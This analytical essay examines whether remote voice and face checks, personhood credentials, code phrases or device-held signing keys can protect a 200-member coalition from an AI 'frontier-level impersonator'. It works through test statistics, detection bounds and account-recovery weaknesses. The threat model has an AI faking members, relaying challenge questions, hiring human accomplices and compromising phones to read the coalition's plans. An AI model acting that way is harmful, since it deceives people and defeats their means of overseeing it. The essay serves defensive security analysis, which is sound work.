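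Ingenium did sign a public statement about a competitor, FaceTec. Ingenium's *Evaluation statement* (2025) reports a test at the High level on one model of Android phone. The testers used four injection methods, which involved emulators or altered software, to deliver 15 kinds of fake, and none succeeded. The work took 30 days, including 20 days of active testing, with the rest spent on preparation and writing. Of the 20 attack types the statement counts, only two were rated High in difficulty. The statement confirms that FaceTec met the limit on rejecting genuine users but doesn't give the rate.

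BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* (2025), about another evaluation of FaceTec, is more useful because it gives the number of attempts. All 48 injections failed, and the product made one error in 50 genuine sessions, which the user overcame by trying again. BixeLab says that the results apply only to the versions and attacks tested, and that the American accreditation programme it belongs to didn't yet cover tests under the European specification.

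### What a run of failed attacks proves

If a product accepts a share p of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest acceptance rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

If all 300 attack attempts in a test fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate is 0.99%. For BixeLab's 48 failed attempts, the limit is 6.1%, just below the 7% threshold that NIST applies to presentation attacks. For 15 failed attempts, it would be 18%.

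If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting in at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and in injection tests they rarely are. Suppose testers send ten fakes 30 times each, and every fake either always passes or always fails. The 300 attempts give only ten independent results, so the limit is 26%, not 1%. Similarly, if a product blocks one type of virtual camera, testers learn almost nothing about the liveness model by sending hundreds of different faces through that camera.

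More fundamentally, the limit applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Laboratories choose attacks from experience, not at random from everything an adversary might invent. Even if Ingenium's two High attack types against FaceTec had been a random sample of all High attacks, the failure of both would be compatible with 78% of such attacks succeeding. Attackers also don't have to use a representative mixture of methods, and one who finds a method that works will use it every time.

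iProov's 40 days can't be converted into an acceptance rate, because the company doesn't give the number of attempts. They can be treated as a search. If testers had a constant chance per day of finding a working method and spent all 40 days looking, finding none would suggest, at 95% confidence, that such a team needs more than 13 days on average. That is a real obstacle for an ordinary fraudster, who can move to an easier target. But a hundred equally skilled attackers, or AI agents, could put in 40 days' work in a morning if they divided the search well.

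Clean results are therefore good evidence that the best products stop known attack methods when attackers put in as much effort as the laboratory did, which is more than most fraudsters will put into one service. They don't establish a low acceptance rate against an attacker who can search for longer or invent a new method. Allgrove argues that any test gives less assurance as attacks change, and that laboratories need to repeat their tests regularly. The FIDO certificate that iProov received in July 2024 is valid until January 2028.

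## The statistical limit on telling an imitation from the original

Laboratory tests cover only the attacks that testers tried, but probability theory sets a limit that applies to every possible check. If imitations are close enough to genuine samples, any check that accepts most genuine users must also accept many imitations. The limit takes a few lines to prove, but finding out how close current imitations are is much harder.

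### The bound and its proof

Let x be everything the verifier receives in one attempt, such as the sound, the video, the timing of the responses and any data about the device. P(x) is the probability that a genuine attempt produces x, and Q(x) is the probability that an imitation does. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set E of possible samples:

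TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The maximum is over all sets E, and the sum is over all samples x. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no sample could come from both.

Any check accepts each sample x with some probability a(x), which is 0 or 1 unless the check involves chance. So

genuine acceptance rate − attack acceptance rate = Σ a(x) × [P(x) − Q(x)]

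Since a(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the check accepts every sample with P(x) > Q(x) and rejects the rest. The sum then equals P(E) − Q(E) for the set E of samples that genuine users produce more often than imitators do, and no other set gives a bigger gap. Therefore

genuine acceptance rate − attack acceptance rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

The proof assumes nothing about how the check works, so it covers neural networks, human listeners and any combination of the two.

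Suppose a verifier can distinguish only four kinds of sample, with these invented frequencies:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Imitations | 30% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Genuine users produce A and B each 10 percentage points more often than imitators do, so the distance is 0.2. A check that accepts only A and B accepts 70% of genuine users and 50% of imitations, and this 20-point gap is the largest possible.

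At a distance of 0.2, any check that accepts 95% of genuine users also accepts at least 75% of imitations. A check that rejects 99% of imitations accepts at most 21% of genuine users.

### The matching limit on AUC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a similar limit on the AUC of any detector. They were writing about text, but the theorem holds for any two distributions:

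AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

By the first bound, a detector that wrongly flags a share f of genuine samples can catch at most a share f + TV of the fakes, and never more than all of them. The formula for the maximum AUC is the area under the line that plots this limit against f. At a TV distance of 0.2, the maximum AUC is 0.68, and an AUC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55. Practical use often requires a larger distance. In an example from Sadasivan and colleagues, catching 90% of machine-written text while wrongly flagging 1% of human text requires a distance of at least 0.89.

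Even the best detector may fall short of this limit. In the example with four kinds of sample, it has an AUC of 0.62.

### Why a phone line cannot help the verifier

A telephone codec turns each sample x into a compressed sample y. Let W(y|x) be the probability of y given x, and suppose the codec treats genuine and imitated speech alike. The distance after compression is

½ Σ_y |Σ_x [P(x) − Q(x)] × W(y|x)| ≤ ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)| × Σ_y W(y|x) = TV(P, Q)

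The inequality holds because positive and negative differences can cancel once the codec mixes them, and the last step holds because the probabilities W(y|x) add up to 1 for each x. More simply, a verifier with the original sound could always compress it and then apply the telephone check, so receiving only the compressed sound can't be an advantage.

Compression doesn't always reduce the distance. If the codec in the example merged A with B and C with D, the distance would stay at 0.2. If it merged A with D and B with C, genuine users would produce A or D 50% of the time and imitators 55%, so the distance would fall to 0.05.

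The result holds only if the original and the imitation pass through the same channel. A cloned voice played through a loudspeaker goes through an extra stage, which can add traces. Detectors' poor results on replayed clones therefore don't prove that replay shrinks the distance between the two.

### Why more speech can help

A longer sample can't make the best possible check worse, because the verifier can ignore the extra speech. How much a longer sample helps depends on what the extra speech reveals.

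Suppose a slight tremor appears in 60% of cloned phrases and 40% of genuine ones, so the distance for one phrase is 0.2. If phrases are independent, counting tremors raises the distance to 0.69 over 25 phrases and about 0.96 over 101. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), a reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, makes this its main argument and shows that the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, presents this result together with the one from Sadasivan and colleagues. The two are compatible because Sadasivan and colleagues limit what a verifier can learn at a given distance, while the reply describes how the distance grows with more evidence.

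The number of samples needed can be very large when each one reveals little. If the tremor appeared in 51% of cloned phrases and 49% of genuine ones, the distance per phrase would be 0.02, and reaching 0.95 would take about 10,000 phrases. A flaw that appeared in 2% of cloned phrases and never in genuine speech would also give a distance of 0.02 per phrase, but about 150 phrases would then be enough. For independent samples, that is the fastest possible growth:

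TV over n samples ≤ 1 − (1 − TV for one sample)ⁿ

In practice, phrases from one call are not independent. If a cloning system produces the tremor either throughout a call or not at all, and genuine callers are equally consistent, 101 phrases provide no more evidence than one. An attacker can also choose the phrases as a set so that the number of tremors looks normal. Still, a bank that listens to several minutes of conversation has more evidence than one that asks for a passphrase of a few words.

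### Authentication as a hypothesis test

Cryptographers have studied the closely related problem of how a receiver decides whether a message came from the real sender or a forger. *Authentication theory and hypothesis testing* (Maurer, 2000) treats this decision as a statistical test between two hypotheses and derives lower bounds on a forger's chance of success when the sender and receiver share a secret key. The forger may invent a message without having seen a genuine one (an impersonation attack) or replace a genuine message with a false one (a substitution attack).

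Maurer (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography*, states the basic bounds. Let K be the key and C the authenticated message as sent. The entropy H(K) measures uncertainty about the key in bits, so it is 128 for a random 128-bit key. H(K|C) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing C, and I(C; K) is the amount that C reveals. For a forger using the best strategy,

chance of impersonation ≥ 2^(−I(C; K))

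chance of substitution ≥ 2^(−H(K|C))

the larger of the two ≥ 2^(−H(K)/2)

The third bound follows because the two exponents add up to H(K), so at least one of them is H(K)/2 or less. *Authentication Over Noisy Channels* (Lai et al., 2009) explains that a genuine message has to contain enough information about the key to convince the receiver, but that this information also helps a forger who intercepts it.

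Laur (2009), in *Message Authentication*, gives a small example with four equally likely keys, which amounts to two bits, and two possible messages. The sender attaches a tag that depends on the message and the key:

| | Key 0 | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag for message 0 | a | a | b | b |
| Tag for message 1 | a | b | a | b |

A forger who has seen no message has a 50% chance of guessing a valid tag. One who sees message 0 with tag a knows that the key is 0 or 1, but still has a 50% chance of guessing the tag for message 1. This matches the bound, since 2^(−2/2) is one half. If each key instead had its own tag, the same for both messages, impersonation would succeed only 25% of the time, but substitution would always succeed because the forger could copy the tag.

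For a 128-bit key the bound is 2^(−64), or about one chance in 18 billion billion, and a known scheme reaches it for short enough messages. With no secret at all, H(K) is 0 and the bound is 1, so the best forger always succeeds. The same is true of a voice or face check if the imitator can generate everything the genuine person would send. These bounds assume the forger has unlimited computing power. Ordinary cryptography gets much more use out of a key by assuming that some calculations are too slow for any attacker.

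Two people can have an advantage over a forger without sharing a key. Maurer (1997), in *Information-Theoretically Secure Secret-Key Agreement by NOT Authenticated Public Discussion*, considers a sender, a receiver and an adversary who hold related data X, Y and Z respectively. If the adversary can use Z to generate a substitute for X that is related to Y in exactly the same way, the receiver can't distinguish the adversary from the sender, and no protocol for agreeing on a secret key is secure. In a voice check, X would be what the customer can say, Y the voiceprint, and Z the attacker's recordings.

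In Maurer's example, a satellite broadcasts random bits and everyone receives them with errors. Suppose the sender and receiver each get 10% of the bits wrong, and the adversary gets 20% wrong. The receiver's bits then differ from the sender's in 18% of places and from the adversary's in 26%. If the receiver asks for 1,000 bits and allows up to 220 disagreements, the check rejects about 0.05% of genuine attempts and accepts about 0.2% of forgeries. But if the adversary's copy is at least as accurate as the sender's, the adversary can add errors until the error rates match, and the check can't distinguish the two. Likewise, an impersonator whose recordings are better than those from the customer's own phone can degrade them to match.

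The 1997 paper mentions that opinions differed on whether identifying a speaker over a voice channel was strong enough authentication, but leaves the question open.

### How many samples the attacker has seen

*Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks* (Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues, 2020) studies a contest that is closer to a biometric check. The verifier holds k samples of a person from enrolment. The attacker has m other samples of the same person, and the verifier demands n samples from anyone who claims to be that person. Both sides know how people vary in general and have unlimited computing power. The verifier chooses a decision rule, and the attacker then chooses the best response to it. Half of all attempts are genuine, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

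If n is no larger than m, the verifier can't do better than 50%. The attacker replays n of the stolen samples. They come from the right person, and the verifier has never seen them before, so nothing distinguishes them from a genuine response.

When the verifier demands more samples than the attacker has, the attacker must invent some, which can introduce errors. Mor and colleagues solve this case for samples that follow a normal distribution around an unknown average for each person. The best attack generates random samples and shifts them so that their average exactly equals the average of the stolen samples. This removes a source of error that would remain if the attacker only generated random samples around the stolen average. The verifier's best response is to accept the submitted samples if their average is close enough to the average from enrolment.

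The attacker's average is less accurate than the genuine person's because it rests on fewer samples. Accuracy depends on the ratios m/n and m/k and on d, the number of independent features in each sample. For a verifier with ten enrolment samples who demands five, their formula gives these accuracies:

| Samples the attacker has | 2 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | Over 99.9% |
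| 2 | 63% | 99% |
| 4 | 53% | 71% |
| 5 or more | 50% | 50% |

Extra features help the verifier a lot when the attacker has too few samples, but make no difference once the attacker has enough. Only the ratios between k, n and m matter, so a verifier who doubles k and n gains nothing if the attacker also doubles m. The verifier can still do well with fewer samples than the attacker if n is large enough.

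The researchers also trained neural networks as attacker and verifier on real faces. The attacker had one image of the person, while the verifier had five and required five more to confirm a match. Against the trained attacker, their verifier was 82% accurate, while ArcFace, a leading face matcher at the time, was 53% accurate, barely better than guessing. But against images of random strangers, ArcFace was 99.8% accurate and their verifier only 90%.

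A frontier-level impersonator has ample recordings, so m exceeds n and this model predicts that authentication will fail completely. But the model treats all of a person's samples as interchangeable. If the verifier asks for a sentence nobody has said before, stolen recordings of other sentences won't pass, however many the attacker has, so the attacker must learn how the person would say the new one. Mor and colleagues say that an attacker with unlimited observations could fool any authenticator, which is reasonable if the observations cover every kind of response the verifier might request. They leave fake audio and video, where successive samples depend on one another, to future work.

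### What the limit leaves open

Working detectors show that the distance is large for the fakes they were tested on, and the bound doesn't show that current synthesis makes it small. A detector with an equal error rate of e accepts a fraction 1 − e of genuine recordings and e of fakes, so the distance must be at least the difference, 1 − 2e. Neural Defend's equal error rate of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5 implies a distance of at least 0.997 between the genuine and fake recordings in that collection, although some of that distance may come from how the collection was made.

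Poor results from any number of detectors cannot prove that the distance is small, because each result sets only a lower bound on it. The error rate of 24.84% that Hong and colleagues measured on unseen generators implies that the distance was at least 0.50, but a better detector might show that it was nearly 1.

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the distance will shrink as models improve, but concede that it is extremely hard to estimate for real text. In one experiment, they used artificial sequences of three tokens, for which they could calculate the distance exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the original. In another, they compared ordinary web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and the estimated distance fell as the model grew. To make the estimate possible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and recorded only which group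 each token belonged to. This compresses the text drastically, so it can only understate the distance, and the distance between the full texts may not follow the same trend. The experiments did not test voices or faces, though better generators will probably come closer to genuine speech too.

An imitation can also succeed when the distance is large, because the bound limits the best possible check and real checks may be far worse. For example, a pseudorandom generator can expand a secret 128-bit seed into 1,000 bits that no known practical test distinguishes from random ones. Yet the distance from true randomness is almost 1, because the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1000 possible strings. Similarly, cloned speech might contain a flaw that would identify it every time but that no defender ever finds.

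The limit is no obstacle when the verifier's evidence includes something the imitator can't produce, such as a response made with a secret key or physical presence in front of someone who knows the person. The distance is then large however good the synthesis is. Tu and Lai (2018), in *Keyless Authentication and Authenticated Capacity*, study a case with no shared key, in which the receiver relies on the noisy physical channel from the genuine sender. This works if the adversary's channel can't reproduce the signal the receiver would get from the sender. A better voice generator would not help an adversary limited in this way.

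## Whether a biometric check can anchor identity in a coalition

An identity anchor is the evidence on which all later recognition of a person depends. For a bank customer, it is usually the passport or other document shown when opening the account. A coalition whose members live far apart might want to use voices or faces instead, since every member already has them and can't misplace them. But a voice or face sent over a network is a poor anchor against a frontier-level impersonator. A face or fingerprint check on a member's own device can still help by unlocking a cryptographic key that other members recognise.

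### Two hundred seats

Suppose 200 people must recognise one another's messages while a frontier-level impersonator tries to join them or speak as one of them. The coalition verifies every member by video, using the live challenges that Firc and colleagues tested. Their system accepted 2.8% of attacks and rejected 11.1% of genuine sessions. If the impersonator attacks each seat once and the attempts are independent,

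chance of at least one impostor = 1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰⁰ = 99.7%

On average, 5.6 impostors would get in, and the check would turn away about 22 genuine members.

These rates come from a study with six volunteers. If the check accepts 0.3% of attacks, the lower end of the confidence interval, the chance that at least one impostor gets through is still 45%. If it accepts 10%, the upper end, at least one impostor is practically certain to get through.

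Whether the checks fail independently matters even more. If a given face swap either fools the check for every member or fails for every member, the chance of any impostor getting in falls to 2.8%, but an impersonator who succeeds takes all 200 seats. The average is 5.6 impostors whether or not the checks are independent. A real impersonator would change its software after a failure, which would raise the chance of getting at least one seat above 2.8%.

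Letting people try again helps both the members and the impersonator. With two independent tries each, the check would turn away only two or three genuine members, but the expected number of impostors admitted would rise to 11. To keep the chance of admitting any impostor below 1% over 200 attempts, the check could accept no more than about one attack in 20,000. Showing that in a laboratory would take roughly 60,000 independent attacks, all of which would have to fail.

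How much one impostor matters depends on what the coalition does. Six false votes among 200 would rarely change a decision. But if the members share plans they need to keep from the AI, a single impostor can read them all.

A video check also verifies a session, but the coalition needs to know who sent each message. Passing a face check at nine o'clock doesn't link a member to a text that arrives at ten. A digital signature provides that link. The member's device creates a private key and a matching public key. It keeps the private key, and the coalition adds the public key to a list. The device uses the private key to compute a signature for each message. Anyone with the public key can verify the signature, and verification fails if even one character of the message has changed.

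### What each arrangement rests on

| Arrangement | What the coalition must trust | What the impersonator must do | How a member returns after losing a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote voice or face matching | The matcher, the liveness check and the reference sample | Produce an imitation that passes | Repeats the check on any device |
| Attested camera | All of that, plus the camera maker and its keys | Fool a real camera, or extract a camera's key | Gets another approved camera and repeats the check |
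| Fingerprint or face that unlocks a key in the member's device | The device, and whoever put the key on the list | Take over the device, or get a false key onto the list | Uses a spare key or enrols again |
| Enrolment in person, then keys | The device, and the people who enrol members | Take over the device, or deceive or corrupt those people | Uses a spare key or meets them again |
| Personhood credential | The issuer and the holder's device | Buy, rent or steal a credential, or corrupt the issuer | Returns to the issuer, then proves membership again |

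Remote matching makes recovery easiest, because a member who has lost every device can still use their face to verify themselves on a new one. An impersonator who can fake that face can do the same.

An attested camera limits this because the impersonator must show the fake to real hardware. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that services verify the sensor's integrity, for example by checking signed statements from the device, and allow them to accept only particular sensors. If the coalition accepts any approved model, the impersonator can buy one, but if it accepts only the camera registered to each member, the impersonator needs that camera, however good the fake is. In that case the coalition identifies the member mainly by the key in the camera, and it could have used a key in the member's phone instead.

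When a member's key is stored on their phone, their face or fingerprint data stays there too. The phone compares each scan with a stored template and unlocks the key for signing if they match. A remote impersonator with a perfect copy of the member's face can't use it without access to the phone's sensor. This is why the US rules count a biometric only together with a physical authenticator.

The coalition receives only a signature from the phone and never learns whose face unlocked it. The owner may have added a partner's fingerprint or given a friend the PIN. If an impersonator gets its own key listed under a member's name at the start, every later signature from that key will verify. Security therefore depends on how keys are added to the list.

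Enrolling members in person is the best available answer to that problem. People who already know the member meet them, scan the public key from the member's phone and sign the member's entry in the list. If one officer enrols everyone, an impersonator needs to corrupt only that officer, so requiring signatures from three existing members is safer.

The meeting has to include someone who knows the member, because an AI can hire a person to attend, possibly with forged documents. If nobody there knows the newcomer, the meeting only links a key to the person who came, and people must still judge whether to trust them. Later signatures prove only that the same key is still in use.

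### Personhood and membership

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The proposal relies on their claim that AI cannot pass convincingly as a person offline or break the best cryptography. An issuer, such as a government or a company, gives each person at most one credential and may rely on identity documents, biometrics or vouching by people already in the system.

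In one version, the issuer keeps a public list of keys, one per person. To use a service, the holder proves that they have the private key for some entry on the list, without revealing which entry. This is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The holder's device also computes a number from the credential and the name of the service. Each service gets a different number for the same person, and that number never changes, so a service can limit each person to one account but can't track them across other services.

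The best-known biometric example is World, whose Orb scans people's irises. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports World's own count of about 18 million verified people. If all 200 members of the coalition hold a World ID, so do nearly 18 million non-members. A valid proof shows that someone holds a World ID, but only about one in 90,000 holders belongs to the coalition.

The coalition could record the number that each member's credential produces and recognise it next time. But it would first have to confirm that the number belongs to the right person, and an ordinary key has the same enrolment problem. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that, by default, these credentials cannot validate the holder's legal identity.

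Personhood credentials are more useful to an open coalition that any human may join, because an AI could otherwise fill it with invented people. If the coalition requires credentials and accepts them from only one issuer, the AI needs a human accomplice for every seat. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, to protect privacy and limit the issuers' power, but a person could then hold several credentials and take several seats.

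Accomplices may be cheap to hire. Porcelli describes Idena, a system that verified people with tests they all took at the same time. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled about 40% or more of its accounts, many of them through pools whose operators paid participants for access to their keys. Porcelli also cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks, including getting around authentication, at a median price of $25. If a rented credential cost the same, 200 would cost $5,000.

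The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* mentions claims that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up for World and then sell their IDs. An accurate iris scan doesn't prevent such sales, because the seller is a real person with a genuine iris.

Porcelli's own proposal replaces the iris scan with the identity data that EU states will issue to residents' digital wallets. A trusted issuer checks the data once and gives the wallet's owner a limited number of anonymous tokens. Porcelli states that this system can't distinguish a rented token from one that the owner has lent to their own software. It only limits how many identities each person can rent out. Renting would be riskier if the system revealed the identity of anyone who used a token too often, or if tokens were designed so that a buyer could steal the seller's secret.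 Both ideas come from the cryptographic literature, but neither is yet part of the standards that the proposal uses.

According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), World ID users can verify with a selfie or an official ID instead of an iris scan by the Orb, and each company decides which level of verification it requires. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that the selfie gives the lowest assurance of the three. A coalition that accepted selfies would again be relying on a remote face check.

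World's feature for Zoom calls comes closer to establishing identity. According to ForkLog, it checks that the Orb record, a live selfie and the current video frame match. If it works, it shows that the person on the screen is the one who enrolled, which would help a coalition that already knows which World ID belongs to which member. An impersonator with a good face swap could probably make the video frame match, so much of the protection would come from the phone that takes the selfie and from the Orb record.

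Some members might also be unable to enrol. World is banned or facing regulatory action in places including Spain, Germany, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it*.

### Recovery by selfie

Members lose phones, and a coalition that uses keys needs a way to let them back in. If that way is a selfie, the impersonator can ignore the key and claim to have lost a phone. Let k be the chance that the impersonator defeats a member's key and r the chance that it gets through recovery. If the two are independent,

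chance of taking over the seat = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − r)

With k at one in a million and r at 2.8%, the result is 2.8%. The strong key has added almost nothing.

Ping Identity sells recovery of this kind. A customer with a new phone enters a one-time code, which may arrive by email, and takes "one look at the camera." The software compares the face with the template from enrolment, restores full access and trusts the new phone from then on. The code adds a second barrier. If an impersonator can read 5% of members' email and the face check accepts 2.8% of fakes, as in the live-challenge study, the chance of a takeover is 0.14% per seat. Over 200 seats, the chance of at least one takeover is still 24%. Ping's face check may accept more or fewer fakes than the one in the study.

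Account recovery is often weak even when it doesn't use selfies. In *Lost & Found*, Rao and Sonkeri (2025) tested recovery on 22 popular websites that support multi-factor authentication and found at least one security weakness on every site. Some sites asked for a second factor at login but not during recovery, so an intruder with access to the owner's email could reset the password, change the recovery settings and lock the owner out. Others left old sessions open after a recovery, so the owner might not notice the intrusion. The sample excluded the 13 most visited sites, which may have better procedures, and the weaknesses varied in seriousness.

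Temoshok and colleagues allow four kinds of recovery: a code the user saved at enrolment, a code sent to a registered address, a code sent to a trusted contact, and repeated identity proofing. For a typical account with two-factor login, the user needs two codes of different kinds, one code plus an authenticator they still have, or repeated proofing. If the service has kept a biometric sample, it need only repeat the step that links the applicant to the identity. For someone who enrolled remotely, that step can be another remote face check, so a system that follows the rules can still rely on a face during recovery.

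Recovery rules are stricter for the most secure accounts, where the user enrolled in person. The user must pass a biometric comparison with the sample taken at enrollment. This comparison is much stronger evidence if it is also done in person, because an impersonator then has to send someone whose face and fingerprints match.

Personhood credentials have a different recovery problem. Worldcoin's *World ID Reset* describes a process in which a holder returns to the Orb to cancel the old ID and get a new one. Because the system protects privacy, the holder then appears to services as a new user, so Worldcoin advises services to offer a second way to sign in, such as an email address or phone number. A coalition that followed this advice could readmit members who had proved only that they controlled an email account. According to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign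 Integrations*, World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, lets people replace keys and recover their accounts. This should make full resets less common.

A coalition of 200 can avoid most of this. Temoshok and colleagues advise encouraging users to have at least two separate means of authentication. If every member keeps two keys in different places, and each key has an independent 5% chance of being lost in a year, about one member every two years will lose both. That member can travel to meet the people who enrolled them.

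The coalition can also announce each recovery to the member's other devices and wait a week before accepting the new key, so a member who hasn't lost anything has time to object. Temoshok and colleagues require a notification but not a waiting period. The delay would be a nuisance for a bank with millions of customers, but a group that handles about one recovery every two years can tolerate it.

### Friends and code phrases

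Experiments offer little support for relying on members who know one another to recognise a friend's voice instead of using a system. Listeners in *PITCH* did barely better than guessing on normal telephone speech, and in a study that Selvarajan and colleagues cite, people recognised synthetic speech as fake about 69% of the time.

Friends have an advantage over these listeners because they know how the person talks and what requests to expect. But the chairman of Fideuram also knew the lawyer whose voice he thought he heard, and the call helped persuade him to send €95 million. His case shows that knowing someone is not reliable protection when the story is plausible and the messages around the call support it, though one case can't show how often friends make this mistake.

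A group can detect an impersonator more reliably than its members can individually, provided they warn each other. If an impersonator telephones ten members in turn and each has an independent 69% chance of noticing, the chance that nobody notices is about one in 120,000. But the first call succeeds 31% of the time, which may be all the impersonator needs. Someone who listens for fakes will also sometimes hang up on a real friend, and the 69% figure doesn't include those errors.

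With a code phrase, members identify each other by a shared secret instead of by recognition. Four words chosen at random from a list of 2,048 give about 18 trillion possibilities, so nobody will guess the phrase over the telephone. Keeping it secret among 200 people is harder. If each member has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that somebody does is 63%. Giving each pair of members its own phrase would limit the damage from a leak, but the coalition would need 19,900 phrases and each member would have to remember 199.

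Phrases are also easy to steal, because an impostor who hears a member say the phrase can use it on the next call. Questions about shared memories avoid this if the friends use each memory only once and have never mentioned it in a message or recording that the AI might have.

The impersonator can still relay the question. Suppose it calls Ana in Ben's voice, and Ana asks where they first met. It calls Ben in Ana's voice, asks him the same question, and passes his answer back to her. Temoshok and colleagues don't count one-time codes typed by hand as phishing-resistant, because an impersonator can relay those too. A signature can resist relaying because the device signs an identifier of the connection along with its response. If Ben's device signs for his connection to the impersonator, the signature will fail on Ana's connection.

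Code phrases are still useful among a few people who talk regularly, especially against sudden requests for money. A family can agree on one without any equipment. But code phrases don't scale to a group of 200 people when an adversary can call all of them at once.

### What a body adds to a key

Biometrics have one advantage over keys, which is that a member can't lend someone their face. Temoshok and colleagues say their rules are meant to stop credential theft, not deliberate sharing, which very few technical controls can detect or prevent. Some members will eventually sell their seats if they can do it by sending someone a file. If the key stays in a phone that checks the owner's face before every signature, the buyer needs the seller to be there each time.

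According to World DAO's *World ID*, face authentication on the phone is meant to discourage people from selling or stealing IDs. The phone compares the user with a single stored template, which is easier than comparing each new person with everyone who has enrolled, as World's Orb does. Each service that accepts World ID decides whether to require the face check, so a sold or stolen ID can still be used with services that don't.

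This makes lending harder but doesn't prevent it. The seller can keep the phone and approve whatever the buyer sends, which is roughly how Idena's pools worked. But an arrangement that needs the seller's face many times a day is less convenient and less private than one that needs a password once. That is a good reason to require a face or fingerprint on the device if a coalition is more worried about careless members than determined traitors.

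People are also bad at looking after secrets. Rao and Sonkeri say that four in five users have forgotten at least one credential in the past 90 days. Users don't have to remember a biometric, which makes biometrics valuable to people who struggle with passwords and PINs.

The same permanence is the main argument against using a biometric as the anchor. If an impersonator copies a member's key, the coalition can remove it from the list and the member can create another, but a member whose face can be reproduced cannot replace it. Some systems can cancel a stored template and make a different one from the same face, but this protects only against theft of the template. Anyone who has filmed the member can still imitate the face, and the frontier-level impersonator has ample recordings of everyone.

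Iris scans are harder to collect than images of faces, but irises are no easier to replace. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, the research institute of the US National Defense University, argues that certification by the Orb, an iris scanner, is permanent even if the company behind it keeps only codes derived from the iris. It also warns that someone who forged these IDs, or blocked people from using them, could disrupt any service that depended on them.

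A face matcher also gives much the same result for a member under threat as for one acting freely. A coalition that uses PINs or phrases can at least agree on a second one that signals duress.

A member who has changed sides will pass all five checks in the table, and keys detect this no better than faces do. The coalition can limit the damage by requiring several people to approve important decisions. Suppose the impersonator controls five of the 200 members, and every decision needs approval from three members chosen at random. The chance that it controls all three is about one in 131,000. If the proposer could choose the approvers, the impersonator would pick three members it controls. Joint approval does not protect secrets, because one traitor can still pass on everything they read.

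### How reliable the keys are

The arithmetic that counted against face checks also applies to keys. If the impersonator has a 1% chance per year of taking control of each member's device, independently of the others, the chance of controlling at least one is 87%. The true rate is unknown, and the devices may not be independent, because one flaw in a popular phone could let the impersonator into most of them at once.

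AI is making such flaws easier to exploit. In an open letter in August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The letter is a warning rather than a measurement, and some signatories sell security services, but it comes from companies that see many attacks and build the most capable models.

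A secure chip in the phone can prevent an intruder from copying the private key, but software that controls the phone may still be able to make the chip sign a false message. Temoshok and colleagues therefore want the user to do something deliberate, such as press a button, for some kinds of authentication. They note that a front camera can capture a face while the owner is using the phone for something else, so a face match doesn't always show that the owner meant to approve anything. Even with a button, malicious software can display one message and have the chip sign another. A separate signing device with its own small screen avoids most of these problems, but it is another thing to carry.

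Keys are a better anchor than remote face checks, even against an impersonator that is good at attacking devices. The impersonator has to break into a member's device to speak as that member, and the coalition can revoke the key once somebody notices. Better voice and face synthesis helps with the break-in only by making it easier to trick the member into installing something. However, an impersonator that could take over any phone at will would defeat every arrangement in the table.

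Signatures also depend on sound mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the algorithms. It says the findings are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

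A broken signature method would be worse for the coalition than a stolen phone. If the impersonator could calculate private keys from public ones, it could sign as any of the 200 members without touching a device, and members would have no indication that anything was wrong. The coalition can prevent this by switching to a post-quantum method before anyone can forge the old signatures. Each member's device creates a new key and signs it with the old one, and the other members update their lists. If the coalition switches too late, an old signature on a new key proves nothing, and all 200 members have to enrol in person again.

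The label "post-quantum" does not guarantee security either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No system in everyday use was affected. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argued that this is about the best time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world is now choosing its new cryptographic methods. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

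Even then, signatures would probably outlast other tools. Public-key encryption needs problems with a special structure that attackers exploit, while a signature needs only a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. One of NIST's post-quantum standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from hash functions, which have this property. A cautious coalition could use it alongside a faster method and accept a message only if both signatures verify.

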